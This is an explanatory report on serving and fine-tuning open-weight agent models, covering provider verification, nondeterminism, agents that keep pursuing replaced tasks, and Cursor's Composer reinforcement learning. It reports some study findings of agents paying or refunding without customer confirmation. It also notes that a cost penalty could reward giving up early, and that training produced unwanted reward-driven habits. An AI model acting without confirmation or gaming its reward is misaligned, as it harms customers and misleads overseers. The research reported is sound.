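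In 2026 Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks:

| Check | What it involves | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Requests with various settings | Failure to enforce the required settings |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, for five minutes | A broken image pipeline |
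| MMMU Pro | Questions about many kinds of images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics with long answers | Errors in stored intermediate results, damage from compressing the model |
| K2VV ToolCall | The tool-call test described above | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format |
| SWE-Bench | Complete software engineering tasks | Faults that affect long work with tools |

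A provider has to pass the first check before running the others. Running all the checks took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 processors each, or roughly 240 processor-hours. Outsiders cannot run the SWE-Bench check, because it needs a test environment that Moonshot has not released.

In the announcement, Moonshot promised a public leaderboard of providers but gave results only for its own service, which scored 91.0% on OCRBench, 98.4% on AIME 2025 and 78.8% on MMMU Pro. The tables from November 2025 are therefore more useful for comparing providers, although many of them have probably changed their software since.

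Passing these checks does not rule out every fault. Fireworks reports that it matched Moonshot's service on the verifier but still saw unstable output when Kimi K2.5 combined reasoning with tool calls, a combination the tool-call check did not cover. Fireworks suspects that the weights cause the instability. It also warns that most tool-calling failures appear only after several rounds of reasoning and tool use.

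The number of providers has grown. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was available from 26 of them in early October (*Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). One generated 150 tokens a second with only 90.1% uptime, and another generated 7 tokens a second with 99.8% uptime. Later that month, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a further trained version (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026).

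Providers differ in other ways that can look like failures of the model. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025, using data from a service that their own company runs. Providers of the same model had different limits on text length, so a conversation that one could process might be too long for another. When a request failed, some providers returned an empty reply with the code for a successful request. Fireworks had this fault when it launched Kimi K2.5 under heavy load, and customers' software did not try again because the requests appeared to have succeeded.

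### Sampling settings and compressed weights

Even with a correct template, the server still has to choose each token using the model's probabilities, and two settings control that choice. Temperature determines how often the server picks less likely tokens. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given share, such as 95%. When users reported poor benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot found that wrong settings explained a significant portion of cases. Its service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons. Fireworks uses the developer's values by default but lets customers change them.

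The right sampling settings can depend on the task. In its published tests of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI used a top-p of 0.95 for single-step tasks and 1.0 for agentic ones, according to the model's documentation, *Kimi K3*. K3 also requires the harness to return the model's earlier reasoning unchanged at every turn. A harness that keeps only the visible replies would omit information the model learned to use in training.

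Providers may also ignore a setting the customer has chosen. In August 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on mathematics problems at its highest reasoning level. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports median scores of 93.3% at six providers and 80% at Microsoft Azure. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested level and used the medium one. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure also scored 93.3%.

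The lowest score in that comparison, 36.7%, came from CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models. Quantization, a common form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and run faster. It can do little harm if the developer prepares the model for it. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward, so the 4-bit version is the original model. The risk is greater when a provider compresses a model that was not trained this way, or does so without telling customers.

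Customers can detect such changes. *Token Arena* (2026) compares token probabilities from a provider's copy and the developer's service on 1,024 fixed prompts, and labels the copy "quantized or modified" if its similarity score is below 95 out of 100. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the provider's output and a trusted copy of the weights. The customer requests text at temperature zero, feeds it through the trusted copy and checks at each position whether that copy would have picked the same token. Small numerical differences cause occasional mismatches even when the provider runs the full model, so the customer measures the size of the mismatches over many tokens. In *DiFR*'s experiments, about 300 tokens were enough to identify 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. A dishonest provider could still pass by running the full model only for requests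 at temperature zero.

Platforms may replace open-weight models with different ones less often than they quantize the originals. *KBF* (2026) tested 42 model endpoints on eleven platforms that resell access to models and found 12 whose answers did not match the reference. Ten of these were for expensive closed models from Anthropic, and two were for the open-weight GLM-4.7. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched on every platform that offered it.

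### Why temperature zero still varies

Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model on one prompt produced 80 different outputs.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of additions, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

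Most of these differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once two runs produce different words, all the text that follows can differ.

The researchers ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, it did not vary. The contest has only 30 questions, so a few changed answers can produce a 9-point variation. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1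 point. A large test can give a stable average even when many individual answers change.

Operators can remove this variation by using calculations whose order does not depend on the batch. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, vLLM produced the same answer in every repeated run with this method, but a task took 42 seconds instead of 26. The slowdown may be worthwhile for an audit or for tracking down a fault. The method does not correct errors such as a wrong chat template.

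### Checking the server before training

An operator who sees a model skip tool calls should first run the same requests on the developer's service, with the same settings. If the model behaves correctly there, the operator should compare the exact token sequences that the model receives in the two set-ups, since a readable version of the conversation would not have shown any of the faults in the prompts for Kimi K2. The operator also needs to repeat the runs, because even Moonshot's service gives inconsistent results on some requests. Customers of a platform that distributes requests among several providers need to send all requests in a test to the same provider. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) did this for its DeepSeek and Qwen models and reported the results for each provider separately.

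Training on a faulty server could make matters worse. If a company had used reinforcement learning to make Kimi K2 call tools more often while vLLM's parser was still discarding calls like `search:2`, the model would have received no reward for choosing the right tool at the right time, and might have learned to call tools less. If the company had instead trained the model on prompts that lacked the assistant's opening marker, the model might have adapted to the omission, and its behaviour could have changed again once someone repaired the server.

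If the failure also occurs on a server that the operator has checked, the weights are a more likely cause. One example is the model's calls to tools it was not offered. Constrained decoding can block these calls, but training may still help the model recognise that it lacks the right tool and tell the user.

A company that has trained its own version of a model can no longer use the developer's service as the reference for how that version should behave. It needs to keep its own reference copy, with the weights, template, settings and software it used in its tests, and compare every new server with that copy.

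## Agents trained on examples that ignore a changed task

A company's own training may cause a model to ignore an instruction, even when the server works correctly. A company usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on recordings of the job done well. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that this training made agents more likely to continue an old task after the researchers replaced it with a new one.

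### What the training loss rewards

Each training example has a prompt, which holds the request, the earlier actions and the current page, and a recorded response. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. For a response of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \frac{(-\log p_1) + (-\log p_2) + \dots + (-\log p_n)}{n}$$

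Here $p_1$ is the probability the model assigns to the first token of the recorded response, given the prompt, $p_2$ is the probability it assigns to the second token, given the prompt and the first token, and so on. The prompt's tokens add nothing to the loss. A response token with a probability of 0.25 adds 1.39 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.98 adds 0.02.

This loss depends on how well the model predicts the response, whichever part of the prompt it uses. Suppose a customer asks for a blue rug. In the recording, the agent searches for "blue rug", opens a product that comes in four colours and clicks "blue". If the model guesses at random among the four colours, its loss on that click is 1.39. It can lower the loss to 0.02 either by reading the colour in the request or by copying it from the earlier search. Training on the recordings doesn't favour reading the request, because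 a competent agent's history always fits the request. But if the customer switches to red after the search, a model that copies from the history will still click "blue".

Liu and colleagues suggest that training may favor copying because the request stays the same throughout a session, while the page and history change at every step. Once the model knows roughly what the task is, the page and history therefore explain more of the remaining errors. They support this with a simplified calculation, which they present as intuition, not proof. They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. Attention to the task description fell during training in most layers of most models. This fits the explanation, but doesn't show that the fall in attention causes the wrong actions.

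### Changing only the task

The tests used three simulated environments: ALFWorld, which has household tasks described in text; ScienceWorld, which has primary school science experiments; and WebShop, an online shop. For each test case, the researchers took one step of a recording and replaced the task, leaving the history and current page unchanged. They replayed each case to check that the recorded action was wrong for the new task and that an agent could still complete that task. In WebShop, the new task differed from the old one in a single product option, such as size.

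They fine-tuned seven open-weight models, separately for each environment, on 1,400 to 1,525 examples. Each model then gave five responses to each of its test cases, which totaled 458 across the three environments. The table gives the percentage of responses that repeated the old action, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4 → 21.1 | 0.5 → 10.2 | 10.0 → 8.6 |
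| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 → 14.3 | 0.6 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.1 → 15.3 | 0.5 → 7.8 | 6.2 → 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 → 18.9 | 1.0 → 9.1 | 6.3 → 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 → 42.9 | 0.0 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 → 37.9 | 0.2 → 13.3 | 2.3 → 17.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 → 55.0 | 2.2 → 33.1 | 4.9 → 22.9 |

Persistence rose in 20 of the 21 combinations, and the largest Qwen model did no better than the smaller ones.

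Part of the rise in persistence may come from the models getting better at the job. An untrained model may fail to produce the recorded action even when that action is correct, and the test counts an unreadable response as not repeating the action. Comparing the final models with the same models after 20 of their 800 training updates should remove some of this effect, and persistence still rose in 20 of 21 combinations in that comparison. The measure also covers only the next action, and a shopping agent that picks the old size can still correct it before paying.

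Persistence still grew when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples in which the agent restates the task before each action. In one case the model correctly repeated that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, then put the first one in a drawer. Training Qwen3-8B on all three environments together limited persistence in ALFWorld to 7.2%, about half the figure for training on ALFWorld alone, but made little difference in the other two environments. Reinforcement learning also raised Qwen3-4B's persistence in WebShop, from 10.0% to 34.8%.

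Teaching the model to reason first has a similar weakness. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on examples that included written reasoning, then tested them both with reasoning and with a prompt that forced an immediate action. Reasoning helped, but its advantage did not grow during training. The models mostly got better at predicting the action straight from the prompt. Leaving the action tokens out of the loss for some examples, so that those examples taught only the reasoning, improved results on unseen kinds of task in most tests.

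### Scoring one response under two tasks

The remedy in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity* is called task-perturbed negative log-likelihood, or TPNLL. For each training example, it takes another task from the training set, one of the ten with the most similar wording. It then computes the loss of the same recorded response twice, once under the right task and once under the wrong one, and takes the ratio:

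$$r = \frac{L_{\text{wrong}}}{L_{\text{right}}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the task makes hardly any difference to what the model expects to do. Training adds a penalty whenever the ratio falls below its value in the model before fine-tuning, $r_{\text{start}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 0.3 \times \max(0,\ \log r_{\text{start}} - \log r)$$

Suppose that before training, clicking "blue" has a loss of 1.2 when the request is for a blue rug and 1.8 when it is for a red one, so $r_{\text{start}}$ is 1.5. Partway through training, the losses are 0.20 and 0.22, and the ratio is 1.1. The penalty is then $0.3 \times (\log 1.5 - \log 1.1)$, or about 0.09, which is nearly half the ordinary loss. If the blue-rug loss stays at 0.20, the penalty disappears once the red-rug loss reaches 0.30, because TPNLL pushes the two losses apart only until their ratio returns to 1.5.

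Because this limit is a ratio, a model can avoid the penalty and still repeat the old action. Losses of 0.02 and 0.03 also have a ratio of 1.5, but at a loss of 0.03 the model still gives each token of the old response a probability of about 97%. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, persistence still rose with TPNLL, but more slowly.

Liu and colleagues trained each model three times with each method. They then measured how often it completed whole tasks of types that were not in its training data. In WebShop, these tasks were purchases from product categories that were not in the training data. The table shows the average success rate in percent and the standard deviation across the three runs.

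| Model and training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, ordinary | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 32.4 ± 2.0 | 50.9 ± 5.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, TPNLL | 65.1 ± 2.8 | 37.0 ± 2.0 | 55.9 ± 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 26.4 ± 2.2 | 30.2 ± 2.9 | 53.9 ± 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TPNLL | 29.9 ± 1.6 | 33.2 ± 1.7 | 57.2 ± 1.0 |

All six averages rose, by 3.0 to 7.2 percentage points. With only three runs, some individual gains could be due to chance, such as Qwen's in WebShop, where the results of ordinary training varied by more than the gain. But chance is unlikely to explain all six.

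The researchers found no loss of performance on familiar kinds of task, and in the June version they report higher success on those too. The drawback is extra computing time, because every example must be scored a second time under the wrong task.

The results depend heavily on the form of the penalty. With the same pairs of tasks, the researchers also tried lowering the probability of the recorded response under the wrong task without a limit. This reduced WebShop success by 6.8 points for Qwen3-14B and 4.7 for Llama. Many tokens in a recorded response, such as those that format the action, are correct for any task, so this method probably suppressed useful behaviour.

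### Which contrasts a dataset needs

If a company's agent persists with old tasks, training it on more recorded sessions will probably lower its loss but may not fix the problem. In unseen recordings, as in the training ones, the history fits the request, so a model can achieve a low loss without reading the request. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained a small Qwen model on recordings of coding agents. Doubling the number of recordings from 500 to 1,000 cut the loss on unseen recordings by about 12.7%, while choosing them by quality instead of at random cut it by less than 1%. At 2,000 recordings, choosing by quality cut it by 3.6%. Han measured loss because models of this size solve almost none of the benchmark's tasks.

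The quality of each step still matters because, as *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out, the model learns to imitate every response in a recording, including pointless searches on the way to a correct result. Most of an agent's attempts at real tasks fail, and training on them would teach the model to associate the request with actions that do not fulfil it. *AgentBrew* (2026) describes a way to reuse such attempts by having a language model replace the original request with one that matches what the agent did.

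Rewording requests adds a less useful kind of variety. In the June tests on Qwen3-8B, training on reworded tasks raised success by 0.4 to 1.1 points, compared with 2.5 to 4.0 for TPNLL. Rewording a request doesn't change the right action, so a model can ignore the request and still choose correctly. The dataset needs examples that share the same history and page but have different requests that require different actions. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) applies this idea to robots by pairing one camera view with several instructions in the training data.

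For the shop's support agent, suppose that a customer has reported a broken kettle and the agent has found the order. A set of examples could continue from this point in several ways:

| The customer's next message | Right next action |
|---|---|
| "I'd like my money back." | Refund the kettle |
| "Please just refund it." | Refund the kettle |
| "Actually, send me a new one." | Order a replacement |
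| "How long do I have to decide?" | Answer, and leave the order alone |
| "It's the other order I meant." (There are two others.) | Ask which one |

The model learns which differences to ignore from the two refund requests and which ones matter from the other messages. It cannot predict all five actions from the history alone.

It is unclear how many such cases a dataset needs. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning learned to choose tools by superficial cues in the prompt, but this habit largely disappeared when the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time. If imitation works similarly, a fairly small share of counterexamples could be enough. But those experiments used synthetic data, and the threshold may differ elsewhere.

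Contrasting examples can also teach a model things the designer did not intend. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on about 21,000 examples from their own simulated office and public collections. The model then solved 99.4% of new simulated office tasks, but its accuracy on part of a public tool-calling benchmark fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. The public examples contained stock refusals, and the model had learned to say that it lacked a tool it had just received. Removing 1,751 examples with such refusals and limiting the number of other examples without tool calls raised accuracy to 84.8%. But the model then called tools too readily, declining 75.0% of requests that no available tool could serve, compared with 88.8% before any training.

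To restore this ability, the researchers first added tasks in which the necessary tool was missing, but the figure stayed at 75.0%. They then tried 1,500 near misses, where the available tools concern the right topic but cannot do what the user wants, and the figure rose to 89.6%. Mismatches that are too obvious can do harm. In *When2Call* (2025), pairing tools at random with unrelated questions made a model of similar size too reluctant to use tools at all.

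The near misses had a serious side effect. In a simulated shop whose tools the model had never seen, it paid, cancelled or refunded without the customer's confirmation 64 times in 547 tasks. It did so 24 times when trained without the near misses and 7 times before any training. Kovalenko and Redchych think that teaching the model to choose more sharply between calling a tool and declining made it less likely to ask the customer to confirm. A shop that trains its agent to recognise unsuitable tools should therefore include examples in which the tool is suitable but the agent must ask first.

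They also tried training against deliberately wrong actions, with DPO and two other methods. All three did worse on unseen kinds of task than the same amount of further training on good examples. Training on corrections of known errors may be safer. According to the *Motif 3* (2026) technical report, the model's developer looks for decisions where an early version tends to fail, generates similar situations and trains on the right action in each.

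### Evidence from stronger models and real websites

The seven fine-tuned models are small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, but larger models also act without a clear task. Liu and colleagues replaced the task with the meaningless text "xxxx" and told the models they could ask for clarification. In WebShop, when the page and history suggested an obvious next step, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted in all 500 responses without ever mentioning that the task was missing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted in 499, though it usually noted the problem first. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in nearly every response when the next step was obvious, but in only 29% when it was not.

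Acting without a task is a different failure from persisting with an old one. In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to the situation of a working agent. They gave five current models 181 tasks on real websites and revised the request partway through. A judging model rated 67% to 69% of the agents' immediate responses to the revisions as appropriate. On 30 tasks where the revisions only added requirements, revealing the requirements gradually instead of all at the start improved 32% of the results, worsened 28% and left 40% unchanged.

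Zhang and colleagues also tested ways to help DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash after a revision. Deleting the record of earlier actions barely changed the share of requirements the model met, so copying from that record was probably not its main problem. Combining all the instructions so far into one up-to-date request, which a harness can do without any training, raised the share from 0.647 to 0.718, and the model took fewer steps.

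None of these studies measured persistence in an agent serving real customers. The replacement test is also artificial because it swaps the task silently, whereas a customer usually announces a change in a new message. A company can test the realistic case on its own recordings by adding a message that changes one requirement and counting how often the model still takes the recorded action. Running this test before and after fine-tuning would show whether the training examples made the problem worse.

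## Composer and training inside the product

Reinforcement learning lets an agent learn from its own attempts instead of copying recorded examples. But the agent usually practises in a simulation, and if the tools or instructions there differ from those in the product, some of what it learns will not carry over. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, tried to remove this difference by training its coding model, Composer 2, in a close copy of the harness its customers use.

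Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. After outsiders reported this, Moonshot confirmed it and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks under a commercial agreement (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Composer 2.5, built on the same base, followed within months. It was still the newest Composer in late November 2026, when users asked for a successor in the forum thread *Please release Composer 3 soon*. A staff member replied that Cursor still planned to release models of that size.

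SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that SpaceX kept the agent harness. The documents on Composer's training predate the renaming and use the name Cursor.

### Choosing a base and adding code

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, compares three open-weight candidates on three tests. The first consists of questions about software libraries, based on cases where earlier Composer models had to look something up. The second measures how many characters the model gets wrong when it reconstructs a file after a long series of edits. The third measures how badly the model predicts Cursor's private code.

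| Base model | Library questions | Errors in reconstructed files | Loss on Cursor's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

Lower numbers are better in the last two columns, so DeepSeek V3.2 won two of the three tests. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 for its generally strong results and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. It ignored how well the candidates already worked as coding agents, because it had found that reinforcement learning changes those skills too much for early scores to predict the final ones. That reasoning applies only to companies that plan a lot of reinforcement learning, since a lightly fine-tuned model will keep much of its original agent behaviour.

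Cursor then continued the model's pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code. It used most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then moved to sequences of 256,000 tokens, and ended with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. To check that continued pretraining helps later stages, the team gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards afterwards. Three versions of one small model are limited evidence, but they support investing in continued pretraining before reinforcement learning.

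### Practising in the customers' harness

During reinforcement learning, each attempt ran on its own virtual machine with a full programming environment. The model could read and edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web. Some of these tools depend on Cursor's servers, so the company ran a second copy of its production system for training. To test the model during training, Cursor used a fixed version of the same system with the real Cursor application.

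Outside evidence suggests that the match between a model and its harness matters. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that OpenAI's models scored higher in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, than in a harness that offers only a command line. The gap was 4% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for the older GPT-5.

Cursor deliberately made training differ from the product in a few ways. In some training environments, it checked tool inputs more strictly so that the model would learn to be precise. In others, it removed tools, which it says made the model easier to steer. It also restricted internet access.

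Reinforcement learning also relies on knowing how likely the model was to choose each token it wrote. One program generates the text and another updates the weights, and rounding can make them compute different probabilities, much as it makes Kimi K2's answers vary between servers. The problem is worse for Kimi K2.5 because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Only about 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters process any one token, and a small rounding difference can send a token to different groups of parameters. Cursor therefore recorded which groups the first program used, filtered out implausible choices, and made the second program use the same groups. In the 4-bit part of the calculation, even replacing exact division with a faster approximation made training break down after about a hundred steps.

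### Scoring attempts against each other

For each task, the model makes several attempts, and each rollout $i$ receives a reward $r_i$ based on whether the code works, how concise it is and whether it follows good engineering practice. Training then compares each reward with the average of the group. For a group of $G$ rollouts, the difference, called the advantage, is

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_G}{G}$$

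The weights $\theta$ change in proportion to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{rollout}_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta(\text{rollout}_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to everything it wrote in that rollout, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest. Rollouts above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.

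Suppose working code gets a reward of 1 and broken code gets 0. If one of four attempts at a hard task succeeds, its advantage is 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If three of four attempts at an easy task succeed, each success has an advantage of only 0.25 and the failure has −0.75, so an attempt with the rarer result has a larger effect. If all four attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Cursor therefore used harder tasks more often as training went on, judging difficulty by how many turns and how much reasoning earlier attempts had needed.

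Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a well-known method of this type, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor left this step out. The reason is clearest from two groups of four rollouts:

| Rewards in the group | Advantages in Cursor's method | Advantages after dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.005, 0.005, −0.005, −0.005 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

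In the first group, half the attempts fail. In the second, all four produce working code, but two lose a hundredth of a point for a flaw such as an untidy comment. Division makes that flaw count as much as the difference between working and broken code, while without division it counts a hundredth as much. Groups like the second become more common as a model improves, because more of its attempts succeed and differ only slightly.

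Cursor also left out the step in which GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. With that step, a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens lowers the probability of each of its tokens only a tenth as much as a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens does, so training discourages long failures less than short ones.

When a task involves more text than Composer 2 can process at once, the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token the model generates for the task, including the summaries, so training favours summaries that lead to working code and discourages those that omit important information.

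### Penalties for drift and length

A model that chases a reward can move a long way from its earlier behaviour. To limit this, Cursor adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of two models differ. The comparison is with a reference model, typically a copy from before the reinforcement learning. With $q(x)$ as the probability of a piece of text under the model in training and $p(x)$ as its probability under the reference, the divergence is

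$$\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) = \text{average of } \log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

over text that the model in training writes. Suppose only two tokens can come next. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the model in training has moved to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is $0.8 \log 2 + 0.2 \log \tfrac{1}{3}$, or about 0.33. If the two models agreed, it would be zero. A change in behaviour has to earn enough extra reward to cover its penalty.

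The training program can't average over all possible texts, so it estimates the divergence from samples. With $r = p(x)/q(x)$, many open-source programs use $(r - 1) - \log r$, which varies less than $-\log r$ when the two models are similar. But if the model writes a text to which the reference assigns 100 times as much probability as the model does, the first formula gives 94 and the second gives −4.6. A few such samples could dominate an estimate made with the first formula, so Cursor uses $-\log r$.

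A second penalty discourages wasted effort. It adds up the tokens the model spends on reasoning, tool calls and replies, the output it gets from tools, and the number of calls and turns, each with its own weight. With $x$ as the total, the penalty is

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1 - q)}$$

The constants $k$ and $q$ (unrelated to the probability above) set how sharply the curve bends. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, chosen for easy arithmetic, the formula becomes $2(\sqrt{1+x} - 1)$. The first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, while going from 99 units to 102 adds about 0.3. Three unnecessary steps are noticeable to a user who asks for a one-line fix but hardly matter in a job that takes hundreds of steps. Cursor found that the penalty trained the model to save time by making several tool calls at once.

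This penalty has to stay small relative to the reward for working code. Otherwise, the model could score higher on a hard task by giving up early than by finishing it.

Cursor also added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor use of tools, such as creating a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. The team watched for unwanted habits during training and added rewards as needed. At one stage the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the command line. Each reward or penalty gives an operator some control over behaviour that testing whether the code works would miss, but it also adds another score that the model can raise in unintended ways.

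### CursorBench and the public benchmarks

Cursor's main measure of success is CursorBench, a test it built itself. The company writes the tasks, decides how to grade them and enters its own models. These were the results, in percent, when it released Composer 2:

| Model | CursorBench-3 | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's harness | 36.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
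| Kimi K2.5, developer's own figures | | 50.8 | 73.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 65.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 | 76.8 |

SWE-bench Multilingual consists of bugs reported in public software projects, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. Cursor ran the models in its own harness, except that Claude's Terminal-Bench score comes from a public leaderboard run that used Anthropic's harness. OpenAI's filters blocked five of GPT-5.4's Terminal-Bench tasks, and these counted as failures.

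In Cursor's harness, Composer 2 beats its base model, Kimi K2.5, by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Measured against the scores Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5, the gains are only 10.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The two companies' set-ups differ in more than the harness, but much of the apparent gain on SWE-bench Multilingual may come from a better fit with Cursor's tools. That gain still matters to Cursor, whose customers use those tools, but a company using the model in another harness could expect a smaller one.

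The larger gain on CursorBench is harder to interpret. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain argues on the company's behalf that public benchmarks have become poor guides to what developers want.

Many public benchmark tasks are isolated bug fixes or puzzles, such as finding the best chess move, and their instructions are far more detailed than real requests. The median CursorBench request has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on the public benchmarks in Cursor's comparison. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two versions of SWE-bench. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, one CursorBench task is an error trace followed by the word "fix".

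Contamination is also a problem, because the tasks in SWE-bench come from public code, which often ends up in training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on one version after it found that leading models could reproduce the official solutions from memory and that nearly 60% of the unsolved problems had flawed tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 73.3% on that version and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although the two differ much more on other tests.

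CursorBench avoids some of these faults because many of its tasks come from Cursor's private code. Jain says the company finds these tasks by tracing finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it. This gives each task a realistic request and a known solution, but it probably leaves out many requests where the agent produced nothing worth keeping. Private code can still leak into training data. Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier copy of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data for that model, which it developed with SpaceX's AI division and released in July 2026. The company left CursorBench out of the launch results and removed the code from the training data for later models.

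Cursor publishes results unflattering to its own model. In early November 2026, after replacing the tasks with longer ones, it listed Composer 2.5 at 27.7%, far below the leading 57.8% of Claude Opus 5.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* had described Composer 2.5 at the model's release as a rival to the leading models at a fraction of their price. By November, 11 other entries on the list scored higher and cost less than Composer 2.5's 68 cents per task, among them versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash. A company that trains its own model has to expect newer general models to overtake its own within months, and needs to budget for training again on a newer base.

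None of these scores measures predictability directly. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows that reinforcement learning raised both the average score and the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in several attempts. The second result counters the common criticism that such training only makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. But for a developer who gets one attempt, the share of tasks solved on every attempt would be more useful. Cursor also has separate tests for ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions to be answered without editing code. These come closer to measuring whether a model follows the rules of a job, but the report's main results cover accuracy and cost.

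### Learning from live users

Cursor can train Composer in a copy of its own harness, but a program that imitates users will get some of their reactions wrong. The company therefore also trains on real sessions, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

The Cursor application records how people respond to the model's work. The company's software computes rewards from billions of tokens of these sessions, then adjusts all the model's weights. The new version goes through a set of tests, including CursorBench, and if it shows no significant decline, Cursor releases it to users and repeats the process. One round takes about five hours. The speed matters because feedback on an older version is less informative about what the current one does, and training on it can push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

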